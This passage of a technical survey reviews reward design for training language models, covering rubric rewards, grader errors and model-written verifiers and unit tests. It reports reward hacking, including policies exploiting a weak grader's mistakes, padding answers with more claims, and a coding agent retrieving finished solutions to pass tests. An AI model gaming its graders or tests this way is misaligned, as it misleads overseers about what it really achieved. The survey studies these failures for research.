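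The team used this evaluator to select training examples but did not test it as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained on about 9,000 programs that the evaluator had approved scored 23.52, compared with 21.61 for an equally large random selection. Filtering made a limited amount of data more useful, but training on all 19,050 programs worked at least as well, with a score of 24.75.

### Whether every fixed reward eventually fails

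The central claim of *The Verification Horizon* is that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its experiments support the narrower claim that two fixed rewards, unit tests alone and static judges of web pages, became misleading during training, and that a better reward helped in both cases.

Neither experiment compares a fixed reward with a continually revised version of the same reward. The team updated the monitor's list of patterns during training but reports no run with a fixed list, so a good fixed list might have worked equally well. The interactive judge for web pages appears to have stayed the same throughout its run, and it remained adequate for training the policy during that time. Longer training might have exposed a weakness.

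Beyond the experiments, the Qwen Team argue that a reward is always an approximation of what people want, and that optimisation widens the difference between the two. They add that people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. This argument is convincing for web design or a request such as "build me a booking system". It applies much less to tasks where a short rule captures the whole goal, such as sorting a list. Where it does apply, people might need to revise the reward even if the policy never improved, because they only notice what they left out once they see a result.

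A footnote also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it sorts every list correctly.

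The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all possible programs, but a reward doesn't need to be one. It only has to work on the programs that the policy writes, and it can reject correct programs that it can't confirm. For example, a checker could accept only programs that come with a formal proof of correctness, which a computer can check mechanically. It would reject many good programs, but it would never accept one that violated the formal specification. The theorem also applies equally to weak and strong policies, and to original and revised verifiers, so it gives no reason to expect a reward to get worse as the policy improves, or to expect a revised reward to escape the limit.

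## Rubrics, fixed and revised during training

Most requests to a chatbot can't be checked with unit tests, and a reference answer helps less when many different answers would be good. A language model can still rate such answers from 1 to 10, but a single rating doesn't show which qualities it reflects. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the judgement into smaller ones. Before training, a language model writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question. During training, another language model, the grader, decides which criteria each response meets.

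### From weighted criteria to a reward

Let cⱼ be 1 if a response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and let wⱼ be the weight of that criterion. With k criteria, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight puts questions with long and short rubrics on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the policy writes three responses:

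| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | yes | no | yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 | no | yes | yes |
| Suggests another painkiller, such as paracetamol | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| *Reward* | | 1.3 / 2 = 0.65 | 1.0 / 2 = 0.50 | 2.0 / 2 = 1.00 |

All three responses meet the last criterion, so it adds 0.15 to every reward and, like DeepSeek's format reward, cancels out of the GRPO advantage. The other criteria can still provide a training signal after one has saturated in this way.

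Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of this formula. If the only criterion is "the answer matches the reference" and its weight is 1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, a program can usually compare two numbers without interpretation, but a grader has to decide whether "be careful with this combination" counts as a warning about bleeding.

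### How a model writes the criteria

Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for a similar number of science questions. The prompt contained the question, a reference answer and an instruction to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check one at a time. Each criterion has one of four labels, which are essential, important, optional and pitfall (a common mistake). The finished rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. For the weighted sum, the researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A response earns the pitfall credit by avoiding the mistake.

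One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric requires the response to calculate the total needed, 780 milliequivalents, but to recommend only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. The figure of 150 comes from the reference answer, so if that answer were wrong, the rubric would reward the same error.

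Model-written rubrics work better for training when the model sees reference answers before writing them. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a policy trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it hadn't. Training on rubrics written by people gave 34.8%.

### What rubric training achieved

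Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. When the grader read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating, the trained model had relative gains over a model trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10 of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The weighted sum did less well, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights potentially brittle.

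Rubrics had a much smaller advantage over ratings against a reference answer than over plain ratings. In the HealthBench test above, the policy trained with plain ratings scored 23.9%, the one trained with ratings against a reference answer scored 31.7%, and the one trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. Adding the reference answer, without a rubric, therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement over plain ratings.

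Rubrics helped most with the weakest grader. When a seven-billion-parameter model did the grading, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the final policies in the main comparison, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from answers that this model grades too leniently. The GPQA-Diamond result is less open to this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

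### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy learns to exploit its grader's mistakes. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (weak or strong). The weak grader was again GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same responses against the same rubrics but did not affect training.

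Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

To follow the grader's mistakes through training, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. They compute it every 25 steps:

1. They list the criteria that the grader credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint.
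2. They find those that all three panel members reject.
3. They divide the weight of the rejected criteria by the weight of all the newly credited ones.

If the grader newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

| Grader during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
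| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise without behaviour getting worse, because once a policy runs out of real improvements, ordinary grading errors make up a larger share of what the grader newly credits. The reward curves are better evidence. With the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, whereas the two moved together with the strong grader.

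The rates for the strong grader may also overstate its errors, because the panel is not obviously right when the two disagree. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of graded answers. On a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts, the strong grader scored 80, the panel members 79 to 81, and the weak grader 75 to 76.

HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, provides an outside check on the medical runs. The starting model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%). The policy trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316. They write that it was still improving at the last checkpoint, but their table shows a peak of 0.319 at step 350, so it is more accurate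 to say that its score had plateaued.

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak grader and medical questions, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each setting had only one training run, but similar results at three sizes make a fluke less likely.

### How graders get fooled

GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here come from the ibuprofen question:

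- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. A criterion might ask for two signs of internal bleeding, and the response names one.
- In 34.6%, the grader filled in something that the response never stated, such as reading a bleeding risk into "be careful".
- In 29.4%, the response was merely on a related topic. It says that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, and the grader credits the criterion about bleeding.

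The weak grader made roughly seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. As the policy improved, it apparently produced more and more of the kinds of responses that the grader had misjudged from the start, rather than discovering new tricks. With the coding agents, by contrast, a rare shortcut such as retrieving a finished solution could spread because it passed the tests so often.

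A panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no grader at all. The policy first answers a question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds that same answer, y, with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log p(y | question) − log p(y | question, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative and approaches 0 as the policy learns to answer without seeing the criteria the way it would if it could see them. The untrained model had plenty of room to improve, since the panel scored it 0.75 on medical rubrics when it could read them and 0.25 when it couldn't. Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak grader, the training reward was still at or near its highest when training ended, so it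 was no help in deciding when to stop.

### What the rubric leaves out

An accurate grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. A response to the ibuprofen question could meet all three criteria, then recommend ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, and still get a reward of 1, because no criterion mentions the dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this by having the panel compare the starting model's answers with those of the policy trained on medical questions with the strong grader. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

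| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down padding, which puts long answers at a disadvantage in these ratings. Someone who wants thorough answers might weigh the results in the table differently, but the loss of factual correctness is hard to defend on any weighting.

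The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while 8.6% was on criteria that require the absence of something, such as a false statement. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, much as the Qwen Team's policy wrote longer code for judges that didn't use the web page. For a given question, responses that met more of the criteria for containing something also made more false claims, but not a larger proportion of them. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. This evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by retraining the policy with rebalanced weights.

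A stronger grader reduced the damage but did not remove it. On medical questions, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

HealthBench revealed the weak grader's errors but mostly not this problem. The trained policy's score rose by almost half, but when the panel rated its answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench rubrics also give 76.1% of their weight to what an answer contains.

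Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from the rubric left their HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, so adding more may not help. They suspect that a model can't write useful pitfalls in advance because it would have to guess which mistakes the policy will make. A rubric writer that sees the policy's outputs can observe some of those mistakes instead of guessing.

### DR Tulu: criteria from the policy's own outputs

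Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, revise rubrics in this way to train a model for deep research, which means searching the web over many steps and writing a long report with citations. Before training, a search engine looks up each question, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in place throughout. Every time a question comes up in training, the system then does the following:

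1. The policy researches the question several times and writes a report each time.
2. GPT-4.1 reads all the reports, the searches behind them and the current rubric. It can add up to five criteria, positive ones for strengths that the rubric misses and negative ones for faults such as copying sources word for word.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the reports on the initial and the added criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
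4. The system deletes any added criterion that gave every report the same score. Of the rest, it keeps a limited number with the largest standard deviation.

The last step keeps the rubric short and informative, but a large spread in scores doesn't make a criterion important. With eight reports and yes-or-no scores, a criterion that splits them four to four has a standard deviation of 0.5. One that catches a single report with an invented source has a standard deviation of 0.33, so it is dropped first if space runs out. A negative criterion is also dropped once it works, because when no report shows the fault, all the scores are equal. If the fault returns, GPT-4.1 has to identify it again.

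Shao and colleagues illustrate the method with two runs on a single question, which asks for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (letting a language model look things up before it answers). The policy had no search tools. Both runs began with one criterion, that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. The rubric stayed fixed in one run, and GPT-4.1 could add criteria in the other. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code, a known habit of Qwen models. GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, and responses containing it became rarer than in the run with the fixed rubric.

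The example shows how revision can catch an unforeseen fault, but it can't show how much revision helps. Almost any addition would improve a one-criterion rubric, and the comparison counts responses that contain code instead of rating the surveys.

The full training data give a better estimate. Without the added criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to two points lower, and the difference grew over 2,500 steps. By comparison, reinforcement learning as a whole raised the finished model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Revision contributed to that gain, but a policy trained on the initial criteria alone also improved. The quality of those criteria also mattered. In a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with rubrics based on a web search, to 55.6 with rubrics written from the model's memory, and to 54.8 with a single general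 rubric for all questions.

### RARE: replacing only the saturated criteria

Choosing criteria by the spread of their scores can discard some that the policy could still learn from. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only after it saturates, meaning that all eight responses in a group earn full marks on it. GPT-5.4 then compares the responses, looks for differences in quality that the rest of the rubric misses, and replaces up to three saturated criteria. The grader, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores the same eight responses on the replacements before the policy updates. *RARE* keeps a criterion on which every response scores zero, because the policy may still learn to meet it.

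The task is to write video scripts from a short request. In one case, all eight scripts earned full marks for including the elements the request named. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its events. Under it, a script whose final reveal accounted for earlier clues kept full marks, while one that explained a ghost as "a fear of failure" got zero because it left the supernatural events unexplained.

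Tian and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on three types of video, with four training runs per method. GPT-5.4 then rated scripts for 596 new requests on 12 fixed measures:

| Rubric during training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.7 |
| Separate rubric for each request, fixed | 72.0 |
| The same, revised with an adaptation of DR Tulu's method | 70.4 |
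| The same, with RARE replacements that reward strengths | 74.0 |
| The same, with RARE replacements that penalise flaws | 75.8 |
| One rubric for each type of video, fixed | 72.8 |
| The same, revised with RARE | 73.9 |

The adapted DR Tulu method did worse than a fixed rubric, so revising a rubric is evidently not enough to improve results. This comparison isn't a fair test of DR Tulu, because its criteria draw on search results, which scriptwriting doesn't provide. Penalties for flaws helped more than rewards for strengths, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that ordinary rubrics contain too few penalties.

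In 78.2% of 3,336 revisions aimed at flaws, the replacement criteria restored some difference between the eight scripts' scores. But of the 846 replacements that had left room for improvement and were still in use on the second pass through the data, 24.5% had saturated too. At the end of training, new scripts still averaged 0.957 out of 1 on the criteria that had dropped out of the rubric, so the policy did not quickly lose the ability to meet them.

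Whole training runs differ in many ways, so Tian and colleagues also compared original and revised rubrics from the same checkpoint, though only for the shared rubrics. The RHYVE study did the same with rewards for a robot arm. At the first revision for each of the three types of video, Tian and colleagues copied the policy, trained one copy on the original rubric and the other on the revised one, and kept both rubrics fixed for 20 more steps. On average, the copies trained on the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. Both copies trained for the same number of steps on the same data in the same order, a control that ROSKA lacked. The difference is small and comes from one revision per type of video.

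### A better rubric or a better-timed one

The shared-checkpoint comparison shows that the revised rubrics were better for those policies at that point in training. But they might have helped just as much from the first step, since GPT-5.4 wrote them on a second attempt with more examples to look at. Training a fresh policy on the revised rubric from the start would test this. If that policy did as well as the one that switched rubrics, the timing would not matter, and a developer could put the same effort into writing one good rubric before training.

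Compute explains little of RARE's advantage. Its most successful version made 7.8% more calls to the grader and the rubric writer than training with fixed rubrics, and both methods used the same number of policy updates. But the extra calls included thousands to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the policy, so the policy trained with revised rubrics received more of GPT-5.4's judgement as well as more current criteria. In *DR Tulu*, a weaker rubric writer worked nearly as well. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, the policy's base model, replaced both GPT models, the average rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Those gains reflect the whole training method, and Shao and colleagues didn't compare revised and fixed rubrics using the weaker writer.

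The choice of final judge is a larger concern, because GPT-5.4 both wrote RARE's replacement criteria and produced the scores in the table. Any bias it has toward certain kinds of scripts could have shaped both. Tian and colleagues therefore asked five computer science students to compare scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the script from the policy trained with revised rubrics in 38 of 60 pairs and the script from the policy trained with fixed rubrics in 13, and the other 9 were undecided. The students judged the same four broad qualities as the 12 measures, such as how well a script fulfilled the request and whether its story was coherent. Because GPT-5.4 had no part in their verdicts, this comparison is the study's best evidence that revision improved the writing, although screenwriters might judge the scripts differently.

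When other models were the final judges, scores on two further tasks rose only slightly, from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on a writing benchmark and from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5 on a general benchmark. Each method had one training run. DR Tulu's benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so they are independent of GPT-4.1's criteria but could have the same blind spot that Mahmoud and colleagues found in HealthBench.

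In both systems the rubric writer is a fixed model, so training doesn't change it, but the criteria it writes still depend on the policy's responses. DR Tulu prompts GPT-4.1 to leave out criteria that apply equally to all the responses. If every report repeats the same false claim, comparing the reports won't expose it, and a criterion against it would be deleted for giving them all the same score. GRPO couldn't learn from that criterion while every report scored the same on it, but it could have learned later, if the criterion had been kept and one report happened to get the fact right. DR Tulu's web searches give the rubric writer some chance of spotting such a claim, while RARE's writer is given only the request, the scripts, the rubric and the grader's comments.

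The risk is greater when the rubric writer is trained along with the policy. Tian and colleagues mention methods that train the writer, such as *EvoRubrics* (2026), whose subtitle describes an "adversarial co-evolution" of the two. A writer rewarded for telling responses apart could pick differences that no reader cares about. The policy would then learn to satisfy those criteria, and its training reward would rise without any benefit to the reader.

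## Language models that write the verifiers

A rubric needs a grader to interpret it, but a language model can also write a verifier as program code. This is the closest counterpart to GPT-4 writing robot rewards in Eureka. Eureka uses the fitness function F to choose among rewards. Choosing among hundreds of verifiers this way would take hundreds of language-model training runs, so developers mostly inspect the verifiers using methods that need less compute and measure the trained model at the end.

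### CURE: one model writes solutions and tests

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, present CURE, which trains a single model both to solve programming problems and to write unit tests for them. Each training problem goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests.
2. A script runs every solution on every generated test and on the ground-truth tests that came with the problem.
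3. Each solution earns one point for every ground-truth test it passes.
4. Each generated test earns a reward for separating correct solutions, which pass all the ground-truth tests, from wrong ones.

The test reward estimates a quantity that Wang and colleagues call μ:

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong solution passes a correct test.
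- p_00 is the probability that a wrong solution passes a wrong test.

The formula comes from comparing one correct solution with one wrong solution. It assumes that the correct solution passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The correct solution gains a point on the wrong solution when the test is correct and the wrong solution fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong solution passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. So μ is the correct solution's average lead per test.

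If μ is above 0, then with enough tests the correct solution almost certainly passes more of them than the wrong one. With m tests, the probability that it doesn't is at most exp(−μ²m/8). By this bound, doubling μ cuts the number of tests needed to a quarter.

### A useful test and a permissive one

Suppose the problem is to print the largest number in a list, and 6 of the 16 solutions are correct. Eight of the wrong ones start from 0 and look for anything larger, so they print 0 when every number is negative. The other two always print the first number.

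CURE sets a test's p_u to 1 if every correct solution passes the test and to 0 otherwise. It estimates p_01 or p_00 from the share of wrong solutions that pass.

| Input and expected output | Correct solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −7 → −3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 |
| 5 → 5 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| −3, −7 → 0 | 0 of 6 | 8 of 10 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
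| −3, −7 → −7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | −1 × 0 = 0 |

The reward is μ times the number of wrong solutions, so these tests get rewards of 8, 0, −8 and 0. The test with the single number 5 is correct, but its reward is 0 because every program passes it. CURE then compares the rewards within the group, as GRPO does, so such a test gets a negative advantage whenever the group's average is above 0.

A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that all the correct solutions pass, even if wrong solutions pass it too. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on that reward, p_01 was 42.2% and p_00 was 14.7%. With CURE's reward, they were lower, at 36.5% and 9.1%, but wrong solutions still passed more than a third of the correct tests.

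The formula also gives every test a reward of 0 when all 16 solutions are correct, because there are no wrong ones to catch. The model can therefore learn to write tests for a problem only while some of its solutions to that problem are still wrong.

### What CURE needs from outside

CURE needs ground-truth tests but not reference solutions. The tests serve the same purpose as F, except that the model trains on them directly.

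This limits what the model can learn about testing, because it gets no credit for finding bugs that the ground-truth tests miss. If a wrong solution passes all the ground-truth tests, CURE labels it correct. A generated test that exposes the bug then fails a solution labeled correct, so the test's reward cannot be above 0.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 problems. On average over five benchmarks, the accuracy of generated tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of single solutions by 5.3 points. When the generated tests were used to select the best of 16 solutions, accuracy rose by 9.0 points. Test accuracy may have risen most because the model can choose an easy input, and the prompt advises it to start with one it can handle reliably.

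In another experiment, a four-billion-parameter model that had been trained using ground truth wrote the tests that rewarded a separate 14-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, the larger model had improved about as much on the benchmarks' own tests as it did when rewarded with ground-truth tests.

### ReSyn: a teacher writes problems and checkers

Zeng and colleagues built the 400 environments of RLVE by hand. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 write a similar number, which they used to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model:

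1. Claude receives one of about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", and writes eight environments for it. Each contains a problem generator with adjustable difficulty and a checker that returns 1 or 0.
2. Claude reviews the code and some sample problems. It favours checkers that test a solution directly, and tasks that are easy for a program but hard by hand. It revises environments that fail the review, and the pipeline discards those that fail again.
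3. Claude attempts problems at five levels of difficulty. The pipeline keeps an environment only if Claude's success rate falls significantly as the difficulty rises.

This left 418 environments. In one of them, the task is to find the path through a grid of numbers with the smallest sum, moving only right or down. On the sample grid in the paper, always moving to the smaller neighbour gives a sum of 25, while the best path gives 24. A model could easily miss the better path when reasoning in words, but the checker computes the minimum with a standard algorithm. Claude can therefore check answers to problems that it might not solve reliably.

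The difficulty filter removes checkers that accept everything or reject everything, because they make Claude's success rate flat. It can miss subtler faults, such as a checker that wrongly rejects more answers as the problems get larger, because this would produce the same falling success rate that the filter tests for.

Nobody trained a separate policy on each environment, so there was no measure like F to choose between them. Benchmarks measured the effect of the whole collection:

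| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (harder reasoning) | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

He and colleagues describe the second result as a relative gain of 27%, but always giving the most common answer for each task would score 13.1%. BIG-Bench Hard is also not fully independent of the training, since some of the keywords came from showing Claude one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks. The maths results are better evidence that the training helped beyond the topics it was built on.

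The ablation compared three sources of reward. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model scored 75.2% with the checkers, 74.9% with reference answers computed by Claude's code, and 68.8% with reference answers Claude worked out in words. Most of the advantage therefore came from using code, and very little from using a checker instead of a computed answer. On the harder benchmark, the model scored between 14.2% and 14.6% with all three. He and colleagues left each method's wrong rewards in place, so the comparison includes their effect on learning but doesn't show how common they were.

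The variety of environments mattered about as much as code. With roughly 16,000 problems in each case, the model scored 75.2% when the problems came from 400 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 71.2% with 25.

### RLAR: a checker for each request

In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5 agent decides how to score responses to each training prompt. The agent can pick a scoring tool from a library, download a specialised reward model, or write a new program, for instance to extract and compare a numerical answer. New programs enter the library only after passing a code review and a check that they run. The library grows when unfamiliar kinds of request arrive, so its growth depends more on the prompts than on the policy's skill.

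The experiments trained two eight-billion-parameter models. For one of them, Llama 3.1, RLAR raised the average score across maths, coding, translation and conversation from 37.8 to 41.7. Having GPT-5 score every answer directly raised the average to 39.9, while using rewards that people had chosen for each subject lowered it to 33.6.

That last figure doesn't show that GPT-5 writes better checkers than people. The human-designed reward for maths compared the final answer with the correct one, yet Llama's accuracy on grade-school maths dropped from 60.5% to 42.4%. The other model, Qwen3, reached 95.3% with the same rewards, so something other than the checker's accuracy must have affected the Llama run. GPT-5 also helped grade the final translations and conversations. Only the maths and coding results were graded without it, using exact answers and unit tests.

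### How often generated verifiers are wrong

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the accuracy of generated verifiers. A model receives a task's instruction and environment and writes a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. The researchers run this program on hidden examples, which include alternative correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool it. The benchmark has 4,993 examples and 222 tasks, which involve calling software tools, changing records in a simulated service, or repairing code.

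All 19 models rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. These are five of them:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Many verifiers failed because they enforced conditions that the task didn't contain. In a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query the rules allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. Another verifier used a list of keywords to count office items, and it also rejected all nine because the list omitted headphones. Yin and colleagues traced such faults in 16 verifiers selected to explain known failures, so the examples don't show how common each fault is.

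Most wrongly rejected solutions came from verifiers that rejected everything. In a separate batch of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 rejected every solution, depending on the settings, and these accounted for over 93% of the false rejections. In GRPO training, such a verifier would mostly waste computation, and dynamic sampling would discard the groups in which every reward is zero.

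Verifiers that reject everything also make the others look stricter than they are, because they lower the overall rate of accepting invalid solutions. If a third of Astra's verifiers reject everything, an overall rate of up to 5.4% means up to about 8% among the rest, the only ones that could help train a policy. *VerifierBench* includes no training, so it can't show how much errors at this rate would harm a policy.

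Human-written verifiers have faults too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and removed 45 because of defects in the original materials. The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which they removed mostly because the benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passes.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

A verifier can also be useless because its environment is broken. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 simulated websites, such as shops and banks, with tasks for an agent to carry out. Only 48.6% of the raw tasks could be completed. Others had broken links, missing buttons or contradictory records.

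Simple programmatic checks raised the share to just 53.2%. Adding language-model checks and repeated repairs raised it to 94.8%. The success rate of people who tried the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%, which is a more independent measure because the repair process is designed to increase that share.

The repairs also helped training. An agent trained on the fully repaired websites succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on new simulated websites, compared with 38.5% when the repairs left out the step that checked whether each task was possible. The agent was a small network with under 10 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for a language model, which can already do some tasks before training.

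### What a reference solution can and cannot catch

A common safeguard is to require a reference solution that passes the generated verifier. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Envs-FORGE*, where they turn existing command-line tasks into new ones. A language model rewrites the instruction, data files, reference solution, tests and software container together. The new task enters training only if the reference solution earns a reward of 1.

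This shows that at least one program can pass, which rules out the verifiers that reject everything in *VerifierBench*. Several other faults survive:

| Fault in the verifier | Does the reference solution pass? | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| It crashes or rejects everything | No | The reference solution |
| It accepts everything | Yes | A wrong solution |
| It accepts only one way of doing the task | Yes | A different correct solution |
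| It misreads the task in the same way as the reference solution | Yes | A separate reading of the instruction |

The Qwen Team's check on GitHub tasks partly covers the second row, because the tests must also fail on the unrepaired code. The last row is a particular risk when one model writes everything. If the model misunderstands the instruction, its solution can pass its tests even though both are wrong. The same thing happened in *VerifierBench* when models tried out their own verifiers. In half of the 16 cases that Yin and colleagues traced, the model had tested its verifier only on solutions that its mistaken condition already allowed.

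Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, try to reduce the risk by having a model work in a fixed order. The model first specifies what counts as a solution and how to check it, then builds the environment. A program computes the correct answer from the finished data instead of using a value the model proposed earlier. A further check looks for other equally defensible answers.

Their main example asks whether a company's Asian metal suppliers are delivering on time. The verifier expects 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, which is below the required 90%. It marks down any answer that includes 12 records filed under a retired name for the same kind of goods. An analyst could reasonably include them, and the rate would then be between 72% and 83%, still below 90%. Computing the answer from real records prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the choice of records still depends on how the model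 interprets the task.

Training on tasks with this kind of safeguard can work despite these gaps. *Envs-FORGE* trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 generated tasks and raised its score on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks from 40.0% to 49.2%. The system estimates how often the model solves each original task, then makes the task harder, easier or just different, aiming for a success rate of 50%. Three methods that ignored the model's success rate also produced 100 verified tasks each, and the best of them reached 46.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on matching difficulty to the model. If the evaluation used the software that counts skipped tests as passes, some of the reported successes could be false for every method.

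### When the author is no stronger than the learner

In RLAR and ReSyn, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote verifiers for training much less capable models. In CURE, the same model writes the tests and learns from them, so it could misread a problem, write a wrong solution, and then write a wrong test that the solution passes. The ground-truth tests limit this risk during training, because a wrong test's reward falls when a wrong solution passes it.

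The four-billion-parameter tester was smaller than the 14-billion-parameter learner, but it was a newer reasoning model and a much better programmer. It solved 74.6% of the problems on one benchmark, while the learner solved 36.4% before training. So CURE, ReSyn and RLAR offer no evidence about a learner that is better at the task than the author of its verifier.

The grid example shows that a model can write a correct checker for problems beyond its own reasoning, as long as the checker can use a known algorithm. Unit tests with expected outputs are harder to write, because the model has to know the right output. A model weaker than the learner may test only easy inputs, which the learner would soon pass every time. It may also fail to anticipate a valid approach that the learner finds, and write a test that rejects it.

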